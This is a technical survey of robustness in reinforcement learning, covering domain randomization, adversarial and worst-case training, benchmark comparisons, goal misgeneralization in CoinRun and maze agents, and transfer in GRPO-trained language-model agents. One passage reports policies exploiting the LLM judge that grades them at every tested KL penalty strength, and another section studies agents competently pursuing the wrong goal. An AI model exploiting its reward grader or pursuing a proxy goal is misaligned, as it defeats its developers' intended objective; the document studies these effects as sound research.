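A policy can learn to recognize a weak motor from its history only if some motors are weak during training. The designer chooses which motors, floors and levels to include in training. Robust RL algorithms automate part of this choice, for instance by searching for the forces that reduce the current policy's performance the most.

### Domain randomization

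Domain randomization leaves the learning algorithm alone and varies the simulator. Chen and colleagues use it for their humanoid robot, and the procedure has three steps:

1. The builder chooses which parameters vary and how far. For the humanoid, link masses range from 70 to 130 percent of their normal values, controller gains from 75 to 125 percent, and command delays from 20 to 60 milliseconds.
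2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for each physical parameter and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. The usual algorithm trains on the resulting mixture of episodes.

Training then aims for the best average return over the mixture:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\omega)\right]$$

Here $\omega$ is the set of drawn parameters and $p$ is the distribution the builder chose. The policy usually doesn't receive $\omega$, so unless it can work out the parameters from its history, it has to use the same behaviour for every draw.

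This can have a downside, as the one-number controller shows. The normal motor strength is $b=1$, and lower costs are better. The table gives the gain with the lowest average cost when half the episodes use a weak motor and half a strong one.

| Motors in training | Best gain | Cost at $b=0.5$ | Cost at $b=1$ | Cost at $b=1.7$ | Cost at $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 1.333 | 1.000 | 1.961 | diverges |
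| 0.5 and 1.7 | 0.79 | 1.577 | 1.046 | 1.133 | diverges |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.48 | 2.367 | 1.371 | 1.035 | 1.240 |

Training on a mix of motor strengths 0.5 and 1.7 helps greatly with strong motors and raises the cost at normal strength by only 5 percent. It also makes the machine worse with weak motors, even though these made up half of the training, because the high costs of overshooting with a strong motor dominate the average. The widest range keeps the machine stable everywhere but raises the cost at normal strength by 37 percent. A policy that uses history could avoid much of this loss.

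Randomizing one parameter does not protect against changes in another that the builder left out, and it can make those changes more dangerous. Suppose the builder expects only weak motors and mixes strengths of 0.5 and 1 in training. The best gain is then about 1.23. If readings on the real machine arrive one step late, its swings grow by 11 percent per step, even with a normal motor. With the gain of 1 from training without randomization, they would stay the same size. The training score does not reflect this added risk because every simulated reading arrived on time.

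A controller designed for one disturbance sometimes happens to tolerate another. The gain of 0.79 in the table, for example, tolerates the same delay with a normal motor. Something similar may have happened with DR-SAC, which combines domain randomization with SAC. Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulated hopping robot, randomizing gravity, the robot's build and the motor gearing during training. Although the training included no delays, DR-SAC scored best among the methods that learn by interaction when commands arrived late.

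Robustness depends on the training objective as well as the range of conditions simulated in training. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a PPO policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 99.6 percent of tests outside its training ranges, but it exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode. SPiDR, which also randomizes the simulator but trains with that limit as a constraint, had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84 percent of episodes.

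### Adversarial training and worst-case updates

Adversarial training has an opponent choose the variations instead of drawing them at random. In RARL, one of the methods in Chen and colleagues' library, a second network applies forces to the robot's body, up to a fixed limit, and receives the negative of the policy's return as its reward. The two networks take turns learning, so the policy keeps training against an opponent that targets its current weaknesses. ATLA works the same way, except that its opponent alters the observations.

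An opponent that is too strong can prevent the policy from learning anything. The settings that one version of RARL uses for a car-racing game suggest that this was a problem. The opponent stays idle for the first 300,000 steps, then applies force only half of the time, and it gets one round of learning for every five that the policy gets.

A worst-case value update needs no opponent. Ordinary training moves the estimated value of an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version uses the least favourable probabilities within some distance $\sigma$ of those in training:

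$$y=r+\gamma\min_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[V(s')\right]$$

$P_0$ gives the training probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $D$ measures how far $P$ departs from them. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses total variation as $D$ in its experiments. With this measure, $\sigma$ is the share of probability that may move from good outcomes to bad ones.

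Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while another always leads to a state worth 6. Ignoring discounting, the risky action is worth 9 under the training probabilities. If up to 0.2 of the probability can shift to the worse state, the risky action's worst-case value is 7, which is still higher than 6. If up to 0.4 can shift, its worst-case value is 5, so a policy that maximizes worst-case value switches to the safe action.

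The safe action keeps its value of 6 because Ghosh and colleagues' theory only changes the probabilities of next states that can already occur. A motor failure that never happens in training therefore stays outside the set, however large $\sigma$ is. Domain randomization has the same limitation when a parameter is left out.

### How large a disturbance to assume

Every one of these methods needs a size: a range, a force limit or a distance. In the motor example, the gain with the lowest worst-case cost over a range is

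$$k=\frac{2}{b_{\min}+b_{\max}}$$

Worst-case training over motor strengths from 0.5 to 1.7 gives a gain of 0.91 and a normal cost of 1.008, which is lower than the 1.046 from averaging, so worst-case training is not always the more cautious choice. Widening the range to 0.5 to 3 lowers the gain to 0.57 and raises the normal cost to 1.225. If real motors never exceed 1.7, training on the wider range reduces performance without any benefit.

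In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) measured this trade-off in a betting game. The agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and bets that the next one will be higher or lower, or doesn't bet. It wins or loses the difference between the two numbers, with losses multiplied by five. The agent estimates how the numbers behave from five samples, trains in a game based on that estimate, and then plays the true game. The researchers repeated this 100 times with new samples, using DQN and a version of it with worst-case updates. Their radius limits how far the next number can move, so it is not comparable with the $\sigma$ above.

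| Assumed radius | Mean reward | Worst 5 percent of repetitions | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DQN) | 0.032 | -0.110 or lower | 0.062 |
| 0.05 | 0.031 | -0.076 or lower | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.015 or lower | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.004 or lower | 0.025 |

A radius of 0.1 turned the losses in bad repetitions into small gains and had the highest mean. Doubling the radius made the agent so cautious that its mean fell below that of DQN. A builder could not have found the best radius from the training score, because DQN performed better in the estimated game. The robust version's advantage over DQN also depended on the heavy penalty for losses, and it disappeared when wins and losses counted equally.

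Ghosh and colleagues varied the assumed size together with the width of a network. Their task was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. They trained in normal conditions and tested with random actions, a weaker motor and poles of different lengths. The table shows the approximate increase in average return from each change, over three seeds.

| Change | Random actions | Weaker motor | Different pole length |
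|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.6 | 60–160% | 30–80% | 50–150% |
| Width from 64 to 256 units per layer | 40–120% | 50–180% | 100–250% |

The width is that of an auxiliary network that helps calculate the worst case during training. The networks that choose actions kept their 128 units per layer, so the result doesn't show whether a larger policy is more robust. But it suggests that someone who tests a large $\sigma$ with a small auxiliary network could wrongly conclude that large values don't help.

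Their published pseudocode makes even this uncertain. It adds a correction to the ordinary training target and trains the auxiliary network to bring that correction close to zero, within a set tolerance. Under random actions, the best tolerance was zero, and at that tolerance a perfectly trained auxiliary network would leave the ordinary target unchanged. For states worth more than 10, a larger $\sigma$ also makes the correction smaller for a given auxiliary output, which is the opposite of what should happen in theory. The gains may be real, but the evidence that assuming a larger disturbance caused them is weak.

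### Seventeen robust algorithms under the same tests

Most papers test a robust method against the kind of disturbance it was built for. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, tests 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones under 273 disturbance configurations. The main comparison tests 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones in 220 configurations across simulated running, manipulation, navigation and driving. Another 44 configurations separate the kinds of shift, and the remaining nine include combinations of shifts.

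Some of the algorithms learn online by interacting with a simulator, while others learn offline from a fixed set of recorded steps. In the main comparison, the researchers trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per configuration. They rescaled returns so that 0 corresponds to a weak reference, usually a random policy, and 100 to a strong reference.

The robust algorithms scored higher as a group at every level of severity. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest of the four levels and 5.1 at the most severe. For the simulated runners, these two levels are changes of 10 and 40 percent in gravity, the robot's build or the motor gearing. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. Lower scores leave less room for a difference, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that robust training stops working.

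Nearly all of the 220 configurations change the dynamics, and the rest are attacks on actions in the maze tasks, so the lead of 5 to 10 points is weak evidence about performance with noisy sensors or delayed commands.

### The base algorithm and the robust addition

A robust algorithm usually adds something to a standard one, so it can score well just because the standard algorithm is good. To separate the effect of the addition from that of the base algorithm, Chen and colleagues compare each robust method with its own base algorithm and with the average of all six standard algorithms. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

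| Type of robust method | Gain over own base | Gain over standard average | Methods compared with own base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, changes the simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changes the learning | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changes the data | -0.1 (-2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (-0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

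The last row is the easiest to interpret because all three methods build on the same algorithm, IQL. They beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but IQL alone accounts for 7.3 of those points. The remaining 2.5 could be due to chance. In the other offline rows, only one method has a matching base, so the two gains are calculated from different sets of methods.

The online gains are larger, but not all of them come from the robust addition. Two of the three methods in the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about five million steps, while PPO, the algorithm they build on, trained for two million. The researchers kept ATLA's published settings, which is reasonable for reproducing the method, but they did not include a PPO agent trained for five million steps, which would separate the effect of longer training from that of the robust addition. ATLA-SA also adds a recurrent network with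 a history of 100 steps and a penalty on policies that react sharply to small input changes, either of which could improve robustness without an opponent.

Learning rates differ too. Plain SAC uses the same rate for actor and critic, but on the running tasks, the critic's rate in RSC-SAC, the third method in the first row, is more than three times the actor's. Li and colleagues found that a faster-learning critic improved robustness even without a robust training method, and their tuned settings also improved a robust multi-agent algorithm.

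The 6.6 points in the second row are better evidence that adding a robust training method helps, because they come from DR-SAC and RARL with PPO, which trained for as many steps as their base algorithms. On the running tasks, DR-SAC also used the same main settings as SAC. It randomized the physics by at most 10 percent there, and most of the tests went beyond that, so at least some of its protection extended outside the training range.

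### Intended and actual protection

The 44 separate configurations show which shifts each method withstands. Among the online methods, DR-SAC, which targets dynamics, did best with shifts in dynamics and with late commands. ATLA-SA, which targets observations, did best with shifts in observations and with disturbed actions. A plausible reason is that wrong observations lead to wrong actions, so a policy that trains with misleading observations also practises recovering from bad actions. Among the offline methods, the best method depended on the kind of shift.

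A method's stated target is thus only a partial guide to its strengths. These comparisons use only the simulated hopping robot, apart from a separate test of misleading cues on a door-opening task. Chen and colleagues caution that the ranking depends on the task and the exact disturbance.

Combined shifts were much harder. When dynamics, timing and other conditions changed together, the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method, RORL, both fell below half of their normal scores. Changed dynamics were the most harmful single kind of shift. The second most harmful depended on the task. Delays cut the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, while moving the goal by 25 centimetres cut a pushing arm's score by about a quarter.

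The size of an input change can also be a poor guide to its effect on performance. In a test of $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, strong blur altered the images only slightly but cut performance to 33 percent of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. This model learned from demonstrations, so the test isn't evidence for or against any of the robust RL methods.

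### When the skill survives but the goal does not

Under some distribution shifts, an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

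Training on thousands of different levels doesn't show an agent whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level if the coin is always at the end. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got a randomly placed coin 59 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the route to the end, so an agent can get it without seeking it, and the paper suggests that the trained agent got it more often only because it was better at staying alive.

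When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would still pick it up in about half of those levels, so it would lose only about 1 percent of its training reward, a difference that would be hard to notice on a training curve. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of every level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere.

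Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese. A few training levels with the cheese far from the corner may therefore reduce this reliance more than many levels with it slightly displaced.

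The misleading goal can also be a useful step towards the real one. In another maze, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to earn the maximum reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Some even tried to reach the inventory icons of keys in the corner of the screen.

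The actor and critic can learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the wall was passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, moving away from the place the critic rated highest. Correcting only the critic might therefore not correct the actor's behaviour.

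### Choosing levels by regret

A builder who knows that the coin's position is misleading can simply vary it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how to find the informative levels without knowing this. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets:

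$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)$$

An opponent chooses levels $\theta$ with high regret, and the policy learns to reduce that regret. If the policy ignores the cheese, the opponent can raise regret by moving the cheese out of the corner, and it has an incentive to keep doing so until the policy follows the cheese.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels, and training finds a policy within 0.02 of the best average return. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so domain randomization could produce it. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 percent of deployment levels, and going to the corner lowers the return by 0.8 in each of them, the policy loses 0.72 on average. By contrast, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the lowest achievable worst-case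 regret loses at most 0.02 under any mixture of the available levels. The comparison somewhat favors the regret-based method, because getting within 0.02 on every level is much harder than getting within 0.02 on average.

Worst-case return, the objective behind RARL, does not give the same guarantee. For example, one maze may be so hard that even the best policy earns 0.1, while in another, following the cheese earns 0.9 and going to the corner earns 0.1. If both policies earn 0.1 in the hard maze, their worst-case returns are equal, so training on this objective does not favor the policy that follows the cheese. Their regrets in the second maze do differ, at 0 for following the cheese and 0.8 for going to the corner.

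In experiments on small grid worlds, domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods did so less often, especially the more advanced ones, but still failed in some cases. The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so practical methods have to estimate regret. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct on unusual levels and that the level generator can produce them. If the generator can only put the cheese in the corner, no way of choosing among its levels will reveal whether the agent has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

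## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

The agents in the cheese mazes started from random weights, so everything they could do came from their training levels. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, so narrow training can also make it lose abilities it started with. For language-model agents, robustness mostly means how well they perform in environments that reinforcement learning did not include.

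### Text instead of sensors and motors

The training loop changes when the agent is a language model, as in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Each observation lists the furniture in the room, the commands currently allowed and the task, such as putting two knives in a drawer. The model writes some reasoning and then a command such as "go to drawer 5". The simulator carries out the command and returns a new description. The model usually receives a reward only at the end, if it succeeds.

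A language-model agent's action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. Training makes whole strings more or less probable. The builder still chooses how much history the policy receives, but here the history is earlier turns copied into the prompt.

Deployment can also change the policy itself, because operators often remove or round some of a model's weights to reduce the cost of running it. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20 percent of the channels in the feed-forward layers of a trained agent. Its performance in WebShop, a simulated online shop, nearly collapsed, although language models usually tolerate such pruning in single-turn tasks. This is probably because one wrong command early in a long task can ruin the rest. Pedley and colleagues found no such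 harm from pruning in running and hopping tasks, but they kept training the remaining weights.

### Group-relative advantages

Many of these agents train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works like PPO without a critic. For each task, the current model plays several complete episodes, called rollouts. If rollout $i$ earns a total reward of $R_i$, its credit is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

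where $N$ is the group size. Every action in a rollout gets the same credit, so a sensible first command in a failed episode becomes less probable along with the mistake that followed it.

If the model plays four rollouts and one succeeds, earning a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout then gets a credit of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73.

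| Successes in four rollouts | Credit for each success | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | -0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | -1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | -1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | n/a |

The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed. *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, gives this as the reason that reducing the group from five rollouts to three lowered performance by 0.9 points.

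Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences in reward. If all four rollouts fail and one loses 0.1 for an invalid command, that rollout gets an advantage of -1.73 and the other three get 0.58, so the model learns to repeat the other three even though they failed.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Builders often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that training started from:

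$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model chose every action with equal probability, the penalty would be equivalent to an entropy bonus. When the reference is a language model, the penalty favours the actions that model already tended to choose.

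Suppose the starting model takes the only rewarded action, worth 1, with probability 0.3. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ takes that action almost always when $\beta=0.1$, 54 percent of the time when $\beta=1$, and 32 percent of the time when $\beta=10$. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried the same three strengths with a modified penalty while training models to chat. The strongest penalty limited what the models learned about chatting, and models trained with the weakest lost more of their mathematical ability.

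The penalty acts only on prompts from the training environment, so it protects other abilities indirectly at best. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives some reason to expect this protection, because it found that the KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot. The penalty is less dependable for its other common purpose, stopping a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies exploited the model that graded them at every tested penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1.

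### Train on one environment, test on the others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with tasks such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity. Each run lasted 150 steps. They averaged the last four checkpoints and repeated every experiment with three seeds.

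The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had almost no ability there to lose. The experiments therefore used two other starting models. The first was trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second had supervised training on expert SciWorld episodes and on episodes that the first model had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the second model's success rates in percent, with results in the training environment in bold.

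| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. Training on ALFWorld produced the largest gain in the training environment and the largest loss elsewhere. Realism did not help, since training on the abstract Sokoban grid preserved more SciWorld ability than training on ALFWorld's household tasks, which resemble SciWorld.

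Liu and colleagues link the differences to the amount of information in a state and to planning difficulty. They measure information in characters, and planning difficulty by the average number of steps the second starting model takes, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Starting success kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 91% |
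| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 86% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 74% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 71% |

Four environments are too few to give strong evidence of a correlation. The rank correlation with the last column is 0.4 for characters and 0.6 for steps. An unrelated property would reach at least 0.4 in nine of the 24 possible orders of four environments, and at least 0.6 in five. Liu and colleagues also considered other properties, which makes a chance match more likely, and they call the evidence indicative.

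The step count is also a doubtful measure of planning difficulty, because it may mostly reflect how often the starting model fails. If the model succeeded as often here as in the main tests, failures account for about 43 steps of Sokoban's 44-step average, and successes took about 7 steps on average, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld.

The amount an agent learns does not fully explain how much it forgets; the choice of training environment also matters. As a test, the Sokoban agent was trained for 300 steps, until its gain in Sokoban (68.4 points) exceeded the ALFWorld agent's gain in ALFWorld (60.6). It still kept 82 percent of its starting success outside Sokoban, though the longer training did reduce that success somewhat.

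### Irrelevant text in the observations

The better evidence comes from an intervention by Liu and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes without changing the goals, commands or rewards. In ALFWorld the text described extra objects, such as a rusty pan, and in WebShop it included advertisements. Domain randomization applies the same idea to simulated physics and appearance.

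Across both starting models, the added text raised 11 of the 15 scores in other environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The average gain was 2.8 points, and the largest was in WebShop after Sokoban training, from 15.0 to 24.8 percent. Success in the training environment never changed by more than about four points, so someone looking only at training scores would have missed the benefit. For the first starting model, the paper reports percentage improvements of 33 to 43 percent, but the success rates it lists imply improvements of 20 to 30 percent.

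This is good evidence that distracting text can help, but weaker evidence that richer states do, because the added text was random as well as long. The gains could come entirely from practice at ignoring random details. A control with equally long text that never changed would separate the effect of length from the effect of randomness.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

The two starting models also allow a test of supervised warm-up. The table shows success rates before and after identical reinforcement learning.

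| Trained on → tested on | Test environment in warm-up data | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban → WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban → ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| ALFWorld → WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld → Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop → Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

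Warm-up protected against forgetting in the environments it covered. The WebShop and ALFWorld examples came from the first starting model and included its failures, so expert demonstrations can't explain the protection in those two environments. Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, became easier to forget. The evidence for this drawback comes from a single environment and differences of about four points, so it is much less certain than the benefit.

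Warm-up was necessary for SciWorld. Reinforcement learning alone left the success rate near zero, as expected from GRPO's formula when almost every group contains only failures.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In the experiments described so far, the model wrote out its reasoning before every command. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave only the command. Without reasoning, success in the training environment was higher in three of seven runs and lower in four, so reasoning did not reliably help there. But in other environments, 13 of the 17 reported scores were lower without reasoning.

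The clearest case is the second starting model trained in Sokoban. Without reasoning, it gained 60.7 points in Sokoban instead of 35.7, but scored lower in all three other environments. After ALFWorld training, the same starting model succeeded in WebShop 30.5 percent of the time with reasoning and 1.0 percent without it. The paper also reports overall losses of more than 200 percent, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The paper's figures give a loss of 36 percent for the Sokoban agent.

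These agents reasoned in both training and testing or in neither, so the comparison can't show at which stage reasoning matters. *GUI-Libra* (2026) separates the two stages for a model that operates apps and websites from screenshots. The model learned from recorded steps and was then tested on whole tasks in AndroidWorld, which uses working phone apps. It succeeded 25.2 percent of the time with reasoning throughout, 18.3 percent when reasoning was switched off only for the test, and 12.2 percent when it had never trained with reasoning. On recorded web tasks, the agent that never reasoned scored slightly higher than the one that always did, 43.4 against 42.7 percent. Reasoning thus helped at both stages in AndroidWorld, but a test on recorded steps could miss the benefit.

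*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the commands a model chose with and without reasoning at successive points in training. Both improved in parallel, so the advantage of reasoning stayed about the same. Copies of the model from later in training were also less likely to be swayed by reasoning that pointed to a different command. When the researchers trained only the reasoning, and not the command tokens, in a random share of the examples, scores on unfamiliar tasks improved in most cases.

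### A second study finds mostly gains

Xi, Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They kept WebShop and ALFWorld and added SearchQA (questions that require a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (a grid world). The table gives the 7B model's starting scores, averaged over eight attempts per task, and how many points each score changed after training in one environment.

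| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | -2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | -9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | -1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | -18.3 | -1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

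Across both model sizes, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, and the average gain over all 40 was slightly more than three points. Transfer within an environment was far stronger. For example, training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

The worst result came from the 7B agent trained on BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available commands at every step, so the agent came to depend on the list and struggled without it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same agent improved in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't provide the list either. The 3B agent, trained the same way, improved on WebShop from 15.30 to 28.36. Training in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and because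 of underspecification, another seed might behave differently.

Later training did less damage to skills the agent had trained directly than to skills it had picked up by transfer. After training in WebShop and then BabyAI, the 7B agent still scored 86.38 in WebShop. When it trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.30 after TextCraft to 23.00 after BabyAI.

### Why the two studies disagree

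The studies' results conflict even in the environments they share. WebShop success fell after training in ALFWorld for both of Liu and colleagues' starting models but rose for both of Xi and colleagues' models, from 15.30 to 21.86 for the smaller and from 28.59 to 34.31 for the larger.

Differences between the starting models may explain much of this. Llama had learned WebShop just before the experiment, and a new skill may be easier to overwrite than the abilities Qwen already had. The scoring also differs, since Xi and colleagues' version of WebShop gives partial credit. No experiment varies these factors separately.

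Xi and colleagues' results also make it less likely that an environment has a fixed value for generalization. TextCraft was the best of their five environments for transfer with the 7B model and the worst with the 3B model. Neither the length of its states nor the difficulty of its planning can explain a reversal between two sizes of the same model.

### Penalty strength, group size and loss

Both studies used groups of eight rollouts throughout. Liu and colleagues also fixed the penalty coefficient at 0.01. Xi and colleagues list using default settings and using only GRPO among their limitations. Few experiments from 2026 vary these settings and measure the effect outside the training distribution, and most of those that do use single-turn problems rather than agents.

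*GUI-Libra* has the most relevant test of the penalty. Success in AndroidWorld was 21.7 percent without the penalty, 25.2 percent with a coefficient of 0.001, 21.7 percent with 0.01 and 20.0 percent with 0.05. These percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, in which case 0.001 beat no penalty by only four tasks. Training rewards with and without a penalty largely overlapped, so they gave no reason to prefer 0.001. The penalty also made success in AndroidWorld easier to predict from accuracy on recorded steps. The correlation between the two across checkpoints was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it.

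*F-GRPO* (2026) covers all three settings, but for models trained on mathematics problems. Its unfamiliar tests are logic puzzles, science questions and instructions with exact requirements. A penalty of 0.001 left the average mathematics score almost unchanged (37.3 to 37.2 percent) and raised the average on the unfamiliar tests from 17.1 to 19.4. Group size had a less obvious effect:

| Group size | Mathematics, one attempt | Unfamiliar tests, one attempt | Unfamiliar tests, any of 256 attempts |
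|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 18.7 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 17.7 | 55.7 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 17.7 | 61.7 |

Larger groups steadily improved performance in mathematics but had no clear effect on single-attempt performance on the unfamiliar tests. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) likewise found that training with two group sizes, one four times the other, transferred about equally well to eight other mathematics benchmarks.

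The last column measures whether the model can still find a correct answer at all, and groups of 8 and 16 did worst. *F-GRPO* offers an explanation. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, including 1 percent that use an unusual method. A group of two attempts contains both a success and a failure only 18 percent of the time, so the model changes slowly. A group of eight does so 57 percent of the time but misses the unusual method 92 percent of the time, so training mostly strengthens the common methods and makes the unusual one less likely. A group of 32 misses it 72 percent of the time. No one has tested whether agents lose rare strategies in the same way, although both cross-environment studies use groups of eight.

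Studies disagree about how the loss function affects robustness. In the main *F-GRPO* comparison, DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets probabilities rise further in one update, beat GRPO on mathematics but scored lower on unfamiliar tests for all three models. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), the average on unfamiliar tests also declined during DAPO training, and changing the objective reversed the decline. But *ProRetrieval* (2026), which trains models to write search programs, found a slightly smaller drop on unfamiliar shopping queries with DAPO than with GRPO (1.5 points versus 2.6).

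*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares its own method for training multi-turn agents with another, GiGPO, in ALFWorld. In rooms not seen in training, the new method's lead roughly doubled to about 12 percentage points, because its success rate barely changed while GiGPO's dropped. The commands and kinds of task were the same as in training, so the result doesn't show which method would preserve more ability in WebShop or Sokoban.

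## How to test whether a design choice changes robustness

Many of the disagreements in the previous sections come from how researchers set up their experiments. Some changed several things at once, some reported only the generalization gap, and some chose their settings using the same disturbances they later reported results on. A better experiment is simple but takes more training runs than many papers use.

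### A basic experiment

Suppose a builder wants to know whether a longer observation history makes a walking robot more robust.

1. Name the design choice and its values, such as 1, 3 and 10 observations, and write down the expected result.
2. Fix the shifts before training anything. State which part of the loop changes, by how much, and whether the change is random, constant or worst-case. One shift might be motors at 80 percent strength, and another a constant sensor offset of 0.1.
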